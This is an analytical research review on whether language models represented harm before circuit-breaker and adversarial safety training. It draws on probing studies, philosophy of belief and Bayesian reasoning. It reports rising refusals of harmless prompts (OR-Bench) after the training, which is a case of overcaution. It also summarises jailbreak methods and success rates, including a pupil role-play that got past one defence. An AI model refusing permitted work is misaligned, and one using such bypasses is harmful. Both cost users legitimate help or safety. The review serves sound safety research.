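Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term. It distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, the retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple decoder could read the object's identity. Computer scientists often call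 any state that carries information a representation, while many philosophers also require that the system use the information. Baker and colleagues don't choose between these definitions, because they serve different research projects. The weakest definition, which requires only that a state carry information, does almost nothing to resolve the safety question, because the words of a request carry information about harm before the model processes them.

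The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes a stricter standard in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A pattern of activations represents a property when it carries information about the property, when the system uses that information in its task, and when the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

For information, Harding relies on probes. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

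$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ measures uncertainty about the property and $H(Z \mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so a low loss proves that the information is there. In the toy example, with the four requests equally likely, $H(Z)$ is about 0.81 bits, and the activation carries all of it. The model meets the condition without ever computing harm.

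Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires an intervention that reduces that information, leaves the rest of the activation alone, and checks whether performance gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract information from an activation, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers, preferring linear and small probes.

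Harding warns that the same activation usually encodes several properties, so an edit aimed at one may disturb another. This is a serious problem when studying harm. In the toy model, $c$ and $i$ together determine whether a request is harmful, so no edit can remove the information about harm and leave both intact. An edit that makes a model comply may have worked by removing information about the topic.

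An attack can succeed because the model misrepresents the request, or because it represents the request correctly and complies anyway. In the first case, the harm signal stays low on a disguised request, so later layers treat the request as harmless. In the second, the signal is high and the fault lies in later processing. Only the second case supports the idea that training connected existing recognition to behaviour.

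*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of Harding's account. It argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion, because it explains nothing on its own, and that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general. The second objection has less force here, because using information about harm to set a tone is different from using it to refuse, and a general claim that a model "represents harm" would not distinguish the two.

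Representing a concept is also different from representing a proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that ordinary probing finds concepts, such as *cat*, and not propositions, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. A harm probe could respond equally to a news report about a bombing and to a request for help with one. Knowing that a request is harmful means representing something closer to a proposition, namely that answering this person would help them hurt someone.

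### Belief and the readiness to form one

Knowledge normally involves belief, and philosophers disagree about what a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes two main views. For representationalists, believing something means having a representation of it that is ready for use in reasoning and decisions. For dispositionalists, it mainly means tending to act and react in certain ways, and the internal structure is secondary. A dispositionalist who focuses on behaviour would be reluctant to say that Mistral believed the disguised requests were harmful, whatever a probe shows, since the model complied with most of them. A representationalist would ask whether the signal was ready for use or merely present.

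A belief need not be all or nothing. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* favours a dispositional view, on which a belief is a bundle of tendencies. For example, someone who believes that the ice is thin readily says so and agrees when others say it. Someone with only some of these tendencies may be in between, so that it isn't quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. A model that labels a request harmful and then answers it would be in this position.

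*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four tests for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The tests are about truth, but they apply fairly easily to harm.

Accuracy means that the decoded answers are right where we would expect the model to be right, but it isn't enough by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that truth probes that scored over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% on sentences with negations, like "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Tsatsos's harm probes had a similar problem with alarming words.

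Coherence means that the answer should not change with rewording and should be logically consistent with the other answers. This is a demanding test for harm, because a jailbreak is often just a rewording. If the signal disappears when someone puts the same request in a story, it isn't a coherent representation of harm.

Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. For example, a direction found using requests about weapons also works for requests about fraud. Use means that the model relies on the representation as it would on a belief. This is hard to test because a belief has no fixed effect on output. Given the same belief, a model that aims to help would act differently from one that aims to deceive.

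Some evidence suggests that language models can meet such standards for truth. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four tests and found strong accuracy in large models and moderate coherence. The directions were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on diverse data, and pushing activations along them reliably changed the models' behaviour. These findings don't necessarily apply to harm, since whether a request is harmful also depends on who is asking and why.

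The philosopher Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) draws the distinction that best fits the learnable claim. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but isn't thinking about, such as the name of their first school. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief. For example, most adults have never considered whether a giraffe could fit inside a washing machine. If asked, they would say no at once, but they would be forming the belief at that moment, from what they already knew about giraffes and washing machines.

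Under the coupling account, the model already represented requests as harmful but didn't use that information when it responded. Under the assembly account, it had the information needed to identify harm but hadn't yet combined it into that conclusion. Either model would do well after a little training, so we can't tell from its success which account is correct.

The analogy is imperfect because a model doesn't store a verdict on each request. Even a long-established harm signal forms only when the request arrives, when the model computes it from its existing weights. Training also changes those weights, whereas a question about giraffes only prompts a person to use what they already have. Training is more like a lesson. A child who can do fractions after twenty minutes of teaching didn't necessarily know fractions before, and may not even have been disposed to believe the right answers.

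### Awareness and blame

Saying that someone "knew" an act was harmful can also be an accusation, since we usually blame people more if they knew than if they had no idea. Philosophers who study the epistemic condition of moral responsibility ask what a person has to be aware of to deserve blame. Their debate is about people, but much of it concerns awareness that doesn't show in behavior, so one can learn from it without thinking that Mistral deserves blame.

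Philosophers disagree about whether someone must be consciously aware that an act is wrong to be blamed for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents the case of Susan, whose libertarian friends say that she has no duty to pay taxes. She isn't really convinced, but she wants to fit in, so she consciously judges that she needn't pay while unconsciously still believing that not paying is wrong. Ishtiyaque Haji calls her "unconsciously aware", and on this view she is to blame. Michael Zimmerman disagrees, arguing that a belief which isn't before the mind plays no part in one's reasons for acting. His opponents reply that background beliefs shape decisions all the time. For example, a person who goes to the park for a break may also be influenced by the belief that friends often gather there, even if they aren't thinking about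 it.

Both sides of that argument ask whether the belief plays a role in what the person does, not just whether it is present, which sets the bar at about the level of the used claim. Neil Levy's later position also requires more than possession. According to the encyclopedia's notes to the same entry, he requires that a person be able to retrieve the information without effort for use in reasoning. A harm signal that could affect refusals only after 150 training steps would hardly meet that requirement.

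A second dispute is about what a person must be aware of to be blameworthy. Suppose John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she breaks an arm. He might be aware that his act is wrong (*de dicto* awareness), or only of what makes it wrong, for instance that it will injure Mary (*de re* awareness). Some philosophers think *de re* awareness is enough for blame. If John knows what the button does and where Mary is, but has never put the two facts together, he isn't aware that he is about to injure her. Similarly, the toy model without $h$ has $c$ and $i$, the features that make a request harmful, but hasn't combined them, so it lacks even *de re* awareness.

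Some philosophers would blame him anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes capacitarian views, on which people can be to blame for failing to notice something they could and should have noticed. An example is a pilot who takes off without releasing the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still. In everyday speech, the pilot "should have known", which doesn't imply that the pilot did know. This doesn't quite match the learnable claim either, because the pilot could have noticed the lock with the abilities they had that day, while under the learnable claim, training can supply new ones.

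The notes also distinguish acting *from* ignorance and acting *in* ignorance. Someone acts from ignorance if they would have acted otherwise had they known, and in ignorance if they would have done the same thing anyway. This suggests a test for a model whose harm signal is missing on a disguised request, which is to add the signal artificially. If the model then refused, it had lacked recognition, but if it still complied, recognition alone wouldn't have been enough.

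### Five things training could have done

Training that makes a model resist attacks could work in at least five ways. In the toy model they look like this:

| Outcome | Before training | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | The model computes $h$, but refusal doesn't depend on it. | Connects $h$ to refusing or stopping. |
| Amplification | $h$ reaches only 0.2 on disguised requests, and refusal requires 0.5. | Makes $h$ larger, or lowers the threshold. |
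| Assembly | The model computes $c$ and $i$ but not $h$. | Adds the step that combines them. |
| New detector | The model computes $c$ but doesn't track intent. | Builds $i$ as well as $h$. |
| Disabling | The model can write working instructions for dangerous topics. | Damages this ability, whatever the purpose of the request. |

Only coupling and amplification imply that the model computed harmfulness before training. Coupling fits the phrase "already knew" better. Whether amplification fits depends on how weak the original signal was. For example, tripling a signal of 0.2 gives 0.6, which is enough for refusal. But if hard negatives produce a signal of 0.18, tripling gives 0.54, and the model refuses those too. In that case the original signal barely distinguished harmful requests from hard negatives, so "knew" would be too strong a word.

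The line between assembly and a new detector is partly conventional. Every detector uses something that was there before, if only the words of the request, so on a loose enough reading all training is assembly. A workable rule is to call it assembly if the model already has each of the separate signals the detector needs and training only combines them, and to call the detector new if training must create at least one of those signals. This rule still leaves hard cases, such as a model that tracks hostility but not intent.

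Disabling is easy to overlook because it produces no detector. A rerouted model that writes meaningless text may only have lost the ability to write certain material. In that case, the toy model would fail on both the miners' question and the bomb request. If it still answers the miners and breaks down only on the bomb request, something in it separates the two, so it has a harm detector by the definition used here. If it breaks down on every explosives question, it has a topic detector at most.

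A single training run could also do several of these things at once. It might connect an existing signal for violence to the model's behavior, build a signal for fraud from the model's knowledge of money and deception, and damage its recall of chemical procedures. An average attack success rate would combine all three effects into one number.

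## Whether robustness to unseen attacks shows a prior concept of harm

The inference from robustness to prior knowledge has five steps. For the rerouted Mistral they are:

1. The training was light.
2. Afterwards the model resisted attacks that the training had not included.
3. The training left the model's other abilities intact.
4. Only a concept of harm that the model already had could explain these three facts.
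5. So the model already knew that the requests were harmful.

The word "only" makes step 4 too easy to refute, since a single other workable explanation would do it. A stronger version is that a prior concept explains the facts better than anything else does. This version also replaces "knew" with the claim that the model computed harm before the training, which leaves belief and blame aside. It is appealing because harm is hard to define in a way that covers weapons, fraud and harassment at once, and the rerouting run lasted only 150 steps. If a model sorts unfamiliar cases correctly after so little training, much of what it needed was probably there already.

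### What the researchers claim

Zou and colleagues describe rerouting as connecting the representations behind harmful outputs to circuit breakers. They attribute its robustness to unseen attacks to those representations not depending on which attack produced the output. They do not argue that this robustness shows a prior concept of harm. A representation can help a model write bomb instructions without marking them as harmful.

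Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviour, which is closer to disabling than to coupling. They write that their results support this but do not yet confirm it, and they leave the mechanism to future work. Casper and colleagues come a little nearer to inferring a prior concept of harm when they say that LAT uses representations of concepts that the network "actually uses for prediction". But they say this to justify perturbing activations, and the claim isn't specifically about harm.

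*Representation Engineering* (2023), by an overlapping group of researchers, explicitly claims that a model recognised harm and complied anyway. Readings of Vicuna-13B's activations separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, even under jailbreaks that often worked. Two recent papers on safety across languages take the same view. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, conclude that one model's weaker refusals in Indian languages are not a failure to detect harm, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) states a similar thesis in its title. Robustness alone is weaker evidence for this view than the activations these researchers examined.

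### Different attacks, similar answers

Rerouting trains on harmful answers, and very different attacks can produce much the same answer. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) defines unsafe outputs as a fixed set of strings, whatever the prompt, and the attacker looks for any prompt that leads to one of them. Suppose training builds a detector that catches 90% of the answers in this set. An attack that used to succeed 95% of the time would then succeed 9.5% of the time, and one that used to succeed 60% of the time would succeed 6% of the time, even if the training data contained neither attack.

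The same reasoning applies to what looks like the most surprising generalisation in Zou and colleagues' study. They took a model that accepts images and attacked it, before and after rerouting, with images optimised to make it comply. Compliance fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. An optimised image is very different from a role-play, but it still draws out harmful text, and the training set for this model included harmful answers to questions about images.

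A detector can also recognise harmful answers from text, without access to the answering model's internals. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a larger model's exchanges and flag the harmful answers. It ranked a random harmful answer above a random safe one 99.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B may already have had a concept of harm before the fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that such a detector is easy to build from scratch.

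Guan and colleagues also found evidence that broad resistance to attacks is not unique to training on a model's internals. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one written answer to another and has no term for activations. Averaged over three models, the success rate of a role-play jailbreak fell from 41.1% to 2.7%. DPO also transferred better between kinds of harm than three methods that steer activations, though the comparison did not include rerouting or LAT. DPO may itself use a harm signal the model already had. But if training on text alone can produce broad resistance, such resistance is weak evidence of what training on activations has found inside a model.

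Apart from PAIR, every attack in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests of LAT leaves the wording of the request alone and adds something before or after it. A harm detector that training built from requests would therefore carry over to these attacks. LAT with embedding perturbations also helped against PAIR's rewordings, so the trained model evidently responds to more than exact wording. But Sheshadri and colleagues still got past it by posing as a pupil who had heard about Molotov cocktails in a history lesson and wondered how people make them.

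Resistance is less dependable when an attack changes the form of the whole conversation. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, rerouted Qwen2.5-7B using only single exchanges, then tried attacks that spread a harmful goal over several turns. Rerouting lowered the success rate of one of them, ActorAttack, only from 76.0% to 63.0%. Adding multi-turn examples from a dataset published with that attack lowered it to 15.5%. The training on single exchanges did generalise partially, since two other multi-turn attacks became much weaker even without the extra examples (Crescendo went from 62.0% to 30.0% and RedQueen from 39.5% to 11.5%).

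The translation results are the hardest to explain by similarity between the attack answers and the training answers. Zou and colleagues translated the harmful requests into six languages. Rerouting cut Llama's attack success rate from 24.8% to 3.3% in Mandarin and from 22.4% to 2.9% in Thai. The training answers were presumably in English, so an answer in Thai would resemble them in meaning but hardly at all in wording. If so, the trained model must rely on something fairly independent of language, which most likely came from pretraining. Kompella and Mahajan found such a harm direction in the multilingual model Sarvam-30B, where the English and Indian-language versions had a cosine of about 0.9 in the middle layers. However, signals for explosives or step-by-step instructions could be just as independent of language, so a detector assembled from them would also work in Thai.

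### Transfer from one kind of harm to another

All these tests change the attack and keep the kinds of harm broadly the same. Zou and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They split the circuit breaker set into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and measured every model on all six. Each figure below is an attack success rate averaged over six attacks, and the "other five" columns average the results for the five categories the model wasn't trained on.

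| Training category | Llama-3, same category | Llama-3, other five | Mistral, same category | Mistral, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Illegal activities | 8.2% | 18.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Cybercrime | 4.4% | 48.6% | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| Chemical and biological | 1.6% | 50.8% | 0.4% | 25.0% |

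Llama trained only on cybercrime gave harmful answers to 4.4% of cybercrime requests and 80.1% of misinformation requests. The original Llama averaged about 43% over much the same six attacks, so the training seems to have given little or no protection outside cybercrime. Training on broad categories worked better. After training on general harm, the highest rate in any category was 20.6%, for chemical and biological requests. Zou and colleagues conclude that robustness depends largely on how close the test category is to the training data.

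If Llama already had a general concept of harm and rerouting connected it to behaviour, cybercrime examples should have worked about as well as any others. Someone who believes in the prior concept can answer that the adapters learned an easier cue. Cybercrime answers differ from ordinary conversation in vocabulary as well as in harm, so training could succeed without the general concept. That may well be right, but it weakens the original argument, because adapters trained on a broad set of examples could have learned many easy cues, one for each kind of harm, and the result would have looked like a general concept.

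Mistral is better evidence for something shared across types of harm. The original model's average over those attacks was about 80%, and training on chemical and biological harm alone brought the other categories down to 25%. Harassment was at 24.2% after this training, even though it shares little vocabulary with chemistry. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models produce all types of harmful responses through one shared mechanism. That would fit Mistral's wide transfer, but a mechanism that produces harmful text need not also recognise it as harmful.

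Single-category training transferred less in Llama than in Mistral. This fits poorly with the prior-concept account, because Llama had more refusal training and so should have had the clearer harm signal. However, the two models' training data differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Zou and colleagues also don't report how often the single-category models refused harmless prompts, so Mistral's wide transfer may come partly from a tendency to break down on any unusual prompt.

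### Refusals of harmless prompts

Standard benchmarks support the premise that training left other abilities intact, but they contain few prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless. When outside testers ran the rerouted Llama-3 on OR-Bench, its refusals of harmless prompts had risen from 4% to 38.5%. Lu and colleagues found a similar increase after repeating the rerouting training with multi-turn data added. Llama's OR-Bench refusals rose from 8.0% to 36.0%, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.3% to 67.7%. Mistral's refusals rose from 4.3% to 55.0%.

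The simplest form of coupling doesn't predict this. The original Llama refused most plain harmful requests and only 4% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, so the basis for its refusals already separated the two fairly well. If rerouting had connected that same judgment to a stronger response, the model should still have treated most of the OR-Bench prompts as harmless. A detector built during training would do worse, because the retain set's only hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) come from XSTest, and these only loosely constrain the detector's boundary near the OR-Bench prompts.

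But amplification can explain the rise. If the original harm signal was already moderate for questions about how explosives work, training that lowered the threshold for stopping would make the model stop on those questions too. In that case, the original signal would have tracked something more like danger than harm.

Lu and colleagues added 500 borderline harmless prompts with helpful answers to Qwen2.5-7B's multi-turn training set. The prompts came from the same source as OR-Bench but not from its test set. OR-Bench refusals dropped from 34.0% to 6.3%. The examples hardly helped on the two handwritten benchmarks, with refusals falling from 20.4% to 18.0% on XSTest and rising from 26.0% to 28.3% on OKTest. The boundary between refusing and answering followed the style of the examples. If the training had tied behaviour to a general concept of harm, corrections on one set of harmless prompts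 should have carried over to the others.

They then added a loss that pushes the model's representations of refusals away from those of borderline harmless prompts. XSTest refusals fell to 10.4%, while ActorAttack's success rate rose only slightly, to 17.5%. So the model could learn a better distinction than the one it had been using. This experiment doesn't show whether the model had already computed that distinction or only had the information needed to compute it.

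Over-refusal can also inflate the robustness figures. A model that refuses everything resists every attack, and a model that refuses a third of borderline harmless prompts owes some of its resistance to over-refusal. A fair comparison therefore uses the same false alarm rate for each method, which can change the ranking considerably. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors that read harm from activations lose their apparent advantage once the false alarm rate is matched.

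### How far robustness moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh all this. Let $K$ be the hypothesis that the model computed harm before the training, $D$ the hypothesis that training built the detector (by assembly or from scratch), and $R$ the observation that the model resists unseen attacks. Then

$$\frac{P(K \mid R)}{P(D \mid R)} = \frac{P(K)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(R \mid K)}{P(R \mid D)}.$$

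The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours $K$. Suppose robustness has probability 0.8 given a prior concept, because the training might fail to connect the concept to the model's behaviour, or the concept might not respond to disguised requests. Given a new detector, suppose the probability is 0.6, because different attacks lead to much of the same output. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. Someone who began at even odds should move to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%.

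These numbers are only illustrative, and people would dispute the second. Someone who thinks that so little training would build a broad detector only one time in ten gets a ratio of 8 and a probability of 89%. We can't tell from robustness alone which figure is right, because that depends on what a little training can build.

The same calculation can include over-refusal. Suppose that, among models that have become robust, a jump like the one on OR-Bench has probability 0.3 if there was a prior concept and 0.6 if there was not. This halves the odds of a prior concept from 4:3 to 2:3, so its probability falls to 40%. Someone who gives more weight to amplification would choose closer numbers, and the probability would fall less. Either way, an argument for a prior concept that counts resistance to attacks but not refusals of harmless prompts uses only the evidence in its favour.

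Moving from even odds to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, so the useful observations are those that a newly built detector would rarely produce. One would be broad transfer from narrow training without extra false alarms. If a model trained only on chemical and biological harm also resisted requests for harassment, and refused no more hard negatives than before, one might give this result a probability of 0.5 under a prior concept and 0.05 under a new detector. That ratio of 10 would raise even odds to 91%. Mistral's results partly fit this pattern, but the refusal rates needed to rule out extra false alarms are missing.

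Another would be robustness from training that contains no harmful examples. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies LAT to 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harm, to try to make the model harmless. This training supplies no labelled harms from which to build a detector, so a large gain in refusals would have to draw on connections between the traits and harm that the model had already learned. Researchers would still need to check that the model hadn't simply become more reluctant in general.

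### Whether the three facts are stronger together

The best defense of the inference is that it relies on the combination of broad robustness, little training and preserved abilities, not on breadth alone. Each is easier to get separately. A short training run might produce a narrow detector, a broad one might take a lot of data, and a model can keep its abilities if training barely changes it. Getting all three from one short run is much harder, and R2D2, the adversarially trained Mistral, had neither the breadth nor the preserved abilities. A prior concept would explain the combination, because training would have had to make only a small connection.

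This argument has some merit, but the three facts aren't independent. If they were, and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.33, the combined ratio would be about 2.4, enough to move even odds to 70%. The retain term penalises changes to the model's representations of ordinary text, which partly explains the intact scores on ordinary benchmarks under either hypothesis. Zou and colleagues also used test cases from HarmBench's validation set to choose their settings, and two of the four losses they compared on Llama failed to converge. Such a search tends to find a combination that works, whatever the underlying mechanism.

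The combination is also not guaranteed on a new model. Lu and colleagues rerouted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and its compliance with harmful requests from HarmBench fell only from 55.4% to 52.8%. Fine-tuning on refusals brought it to 16.3%. They suggest that reasoning models may have a different representation space. If so, a short rerouting run needs more than a harm signal somewhere in the model to succeed, and its result is weaker evidence about whether the signal exists. The comparison with R2D2 has a similar weakness. R2D2's adversarial training concentrated on one attack on the input, whereas rerouting targets harmful answers, and this may explain the difference in breadth.

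The reply does show that the training probably drew on structure the model already had. This is strong evidence against a detector built from scratch, but much weaker evidence against one assembled from existing signals for topic, intent and the form of the answer. Suppose the three facts together have probability 0.4 given a prior harm concept, 0.3 given assembly and 0.02 given a detector built from scratch. If the three explanations start out equally likely, their probabilities become about 56%, 42% and 3%.

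## Whether harm could be read from the model before the training

Examining a model's activations before internals-based training is a more direct way to find out what it computed at that point. Nearly all the evidence comes from probes, and many of the results are AUCs (areas under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on how the scores compare, it doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a prompt harmful.

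How to interpret a result depends on whether the probe reads a base model or a chat model, and whether it reads the request or the answer.

### Evidence that harm was readable

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, conclude that language models learn ethical concepts during pretraining rather than safety training. They took harmful questions from three public datasets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write harmless ones. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell the two apart from the activation of the prompt's last token. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance on the token embeddings, approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% a few layers later. They base their conclusion about pretraining on the finding that results were about the same for base models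 and chat models.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that jailbreaks leave this early recognition intact, but they tested this claim only on chat models. Their classifiers sorted prompts into harmless requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, with 97% to 99.8% accuracy by the sixth layer. Some of the jailbreaks contained GCG's odd strings of tokens, so a classifier could identify them without any information about harm. A better test would apply the same jailbreaks to harmless requests and check whether a probe could still tell them from harmful ones.

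In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) ask whether a model "already knows" that content is harmful, and they interpret their results as support for the idea. They trained a probe, a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 99% on a dataset containing only undisguised requests and 83% and 84% on two others. However, the probe is large enough to combine topic and intent by itself, so its success is little evidence that Llama had already combined them.

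The probe results closest to the Mistral case come from Zou and colleagues. They trained probes on the unmodified instruct models, using the same circuit breaker and retain sets as for rerouting. The probes read every token of the answer, at layer 16 in Mistral and at the last layer in Llama-3. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and put a refusal in its place. Zou and colleagues set the thresholds so that false alarms on ordinary user requests roughly matched those of the rerouted models. The attack success rates were:

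| | Original model | Linear probe | Small network probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, plain requests | 57.8% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| Mistral, hand-written disguises | 77.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Mistral, average of five settings | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3, average of five settings | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

On average, the linear probe achieved 89% of rerouting's reduction on Mistral and 80% on Llama-3. The small network did slightly better than rerouting on the hand-written disguises. Before the training, Mistral's activations therefore already contained most of the information rerouting needed to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and a weighted sum of them was enough to extract it.

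The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the attackers didn't know about them or optimise against them. The probes were also applied to answers, so they show that Mistral's activations distinguished harmful text while Mistral was writing it, but not that they distinguished the disguised request from a harmless one. And the probes were trained on the same labels as the adapters, so either could have combined separate signals into a harm detector.

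Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, studied the reverse of safety training by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on harmful answers. This raised the model's average score on a harmfulness classifier from 0.05 to about 0.74. Linear probes trained on 15,000 examples, half of them unsafe, were no more accurate on the fine-tuned model than on the original. Rosati and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning uses information about harm that the model already contains.

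This shows that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while the information about harm that can be read from it stays about the same. It is weaker evidence about safety training, because harmful fine-tuning trains a model to answer everything, which doesn't require a harm detector. The model that Rosati and colleagues call "base" is also a chat model, so its harm information could have come from refusal training.

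Their defence, RepNoise, gives more reason to think that models use the information. It trains the model to make harmful answers unlikely and also pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. This lowered the probes' accuracy, and later harmful fine-tuning did not restore it. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the harmfulness score was 0.12 with RepNoise and 0.70 with a version without the noise, which had not lowered the probes' accuracy. So harmful answers seem to depend on information that the noise removed. However, the model might need that information to write harmful text even if none of it marks the text as harmful.

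### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos provides the most careful evidence that harm can be read from a model before refusal training. The study applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to the instruct version described earlier and to a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by fine-tuning that base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model.

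Each probe took as input the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer. The training prompts came from XSTest, and Tsatsos always tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. For instance, a probe tested on "How can I kill a Python process?" had not been trained on other prompts with the same kind of double meaning.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Change on distilled model | Change on instruct model | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, instruct |
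|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The rotation is the angle between the base model's direction from safe to unsafe prompts and the successor's. Some angles are large, but the AUC hardly changed. On a separate set of prompts from OR-Bench, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

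A probe can still work after the direction between the average harmful and harmless activations rotates, because it measures only position along its own direction. Suppose the two averages differ by (5, 0) in the base model, and the probe uses only the first entry. If they differ by (5, 3) in the successor, the direction between them has rotated by 31 degrees. But they are still 5 apart on the first entry, so the probe may work as well as before.

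If the difference had only turned, without growing, the probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the groups, which is 82% for 35 degrees. To compare this with the results, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $d'$ is the distance between the groups' averages in units of their spread. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on the successor had an AUC of 0.881, which gives a separation of 1.67. The base model's probe had 0.875, which gives 1.63. It therefore kept 98% of the separation. All four distilled models kept more than the angle predicted, between 88% and 98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores. The instruct models showed no consistent pattern.

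Refusal training probably didn't create the difference that the probes detect, because the difference was already in the base models and the same probe could still detect it after training. It's less clear that the difference has anything to do with harm in particular. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median, and these rotated by similar amounts under distillation. Models seem to preserve many properties of a prompt through fine-tuning, so a probe that detected only phrasing might have transferred just as well.

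### What else the probes could be reading

A probe can use anything that separates the two groups of prompts, so a high score has to be checked against controls. The simplest control is to assign the labels at random. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred prompts perfectly even with random labels, but it should then do no better than chance on new prompts. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels of their harmless prompts and got accuracies close to 50% for most models, though Mistral and Llama-3 reached about 66% with the chat format.

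Zhou and colleagues then tried to separate the harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude. The classifiers were about 95% accurate, almost as accurate as they were at detecting harm. The researchers found this surprising and could not tell whether it was due to length, since the Claude prompts averaged 14 tokens and the GPT-4 prompts 10. This is a serious problem for their main result, because the harmful and harmless prompts also came from different sources, and the classifiers may have been recognising the source instead of the harm.

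Tests with random labels can't reveal this kind of mistake. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also points out that such tests don't show what separates the groups. In its own prompts, length alone distinguished harmful from harmless with an AUC of 0.654.

Zhou and colleagues also treat near-chance accuracy on token embeddings as evidence that their classifiers don't overfit. But the last token's embedding contains no information about the rest of the prompt. The first layer's attention brings in the other words, and after that layer their small neural network classifier already sorted harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts with 97% to 99% accuracy. One layer is unlikely to compute much about ethics, so the classifier could probably tell the prompts apart by their words alone.

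#### Comparing probes with the words alone

Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the prompt's words shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on the model's representations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes classified over 98% of prompts correctly when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases got between 84% and 100% right, and usually more than 95%.

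The probes did badly on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 99.5% on its own datasets but detected only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter version was trained on a different set of harmful questions and detected 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the probes in this test flagged at most about 17% of them. The probes had evidently learned to recognise the phrasing of requests in datasets of harmful prompts.

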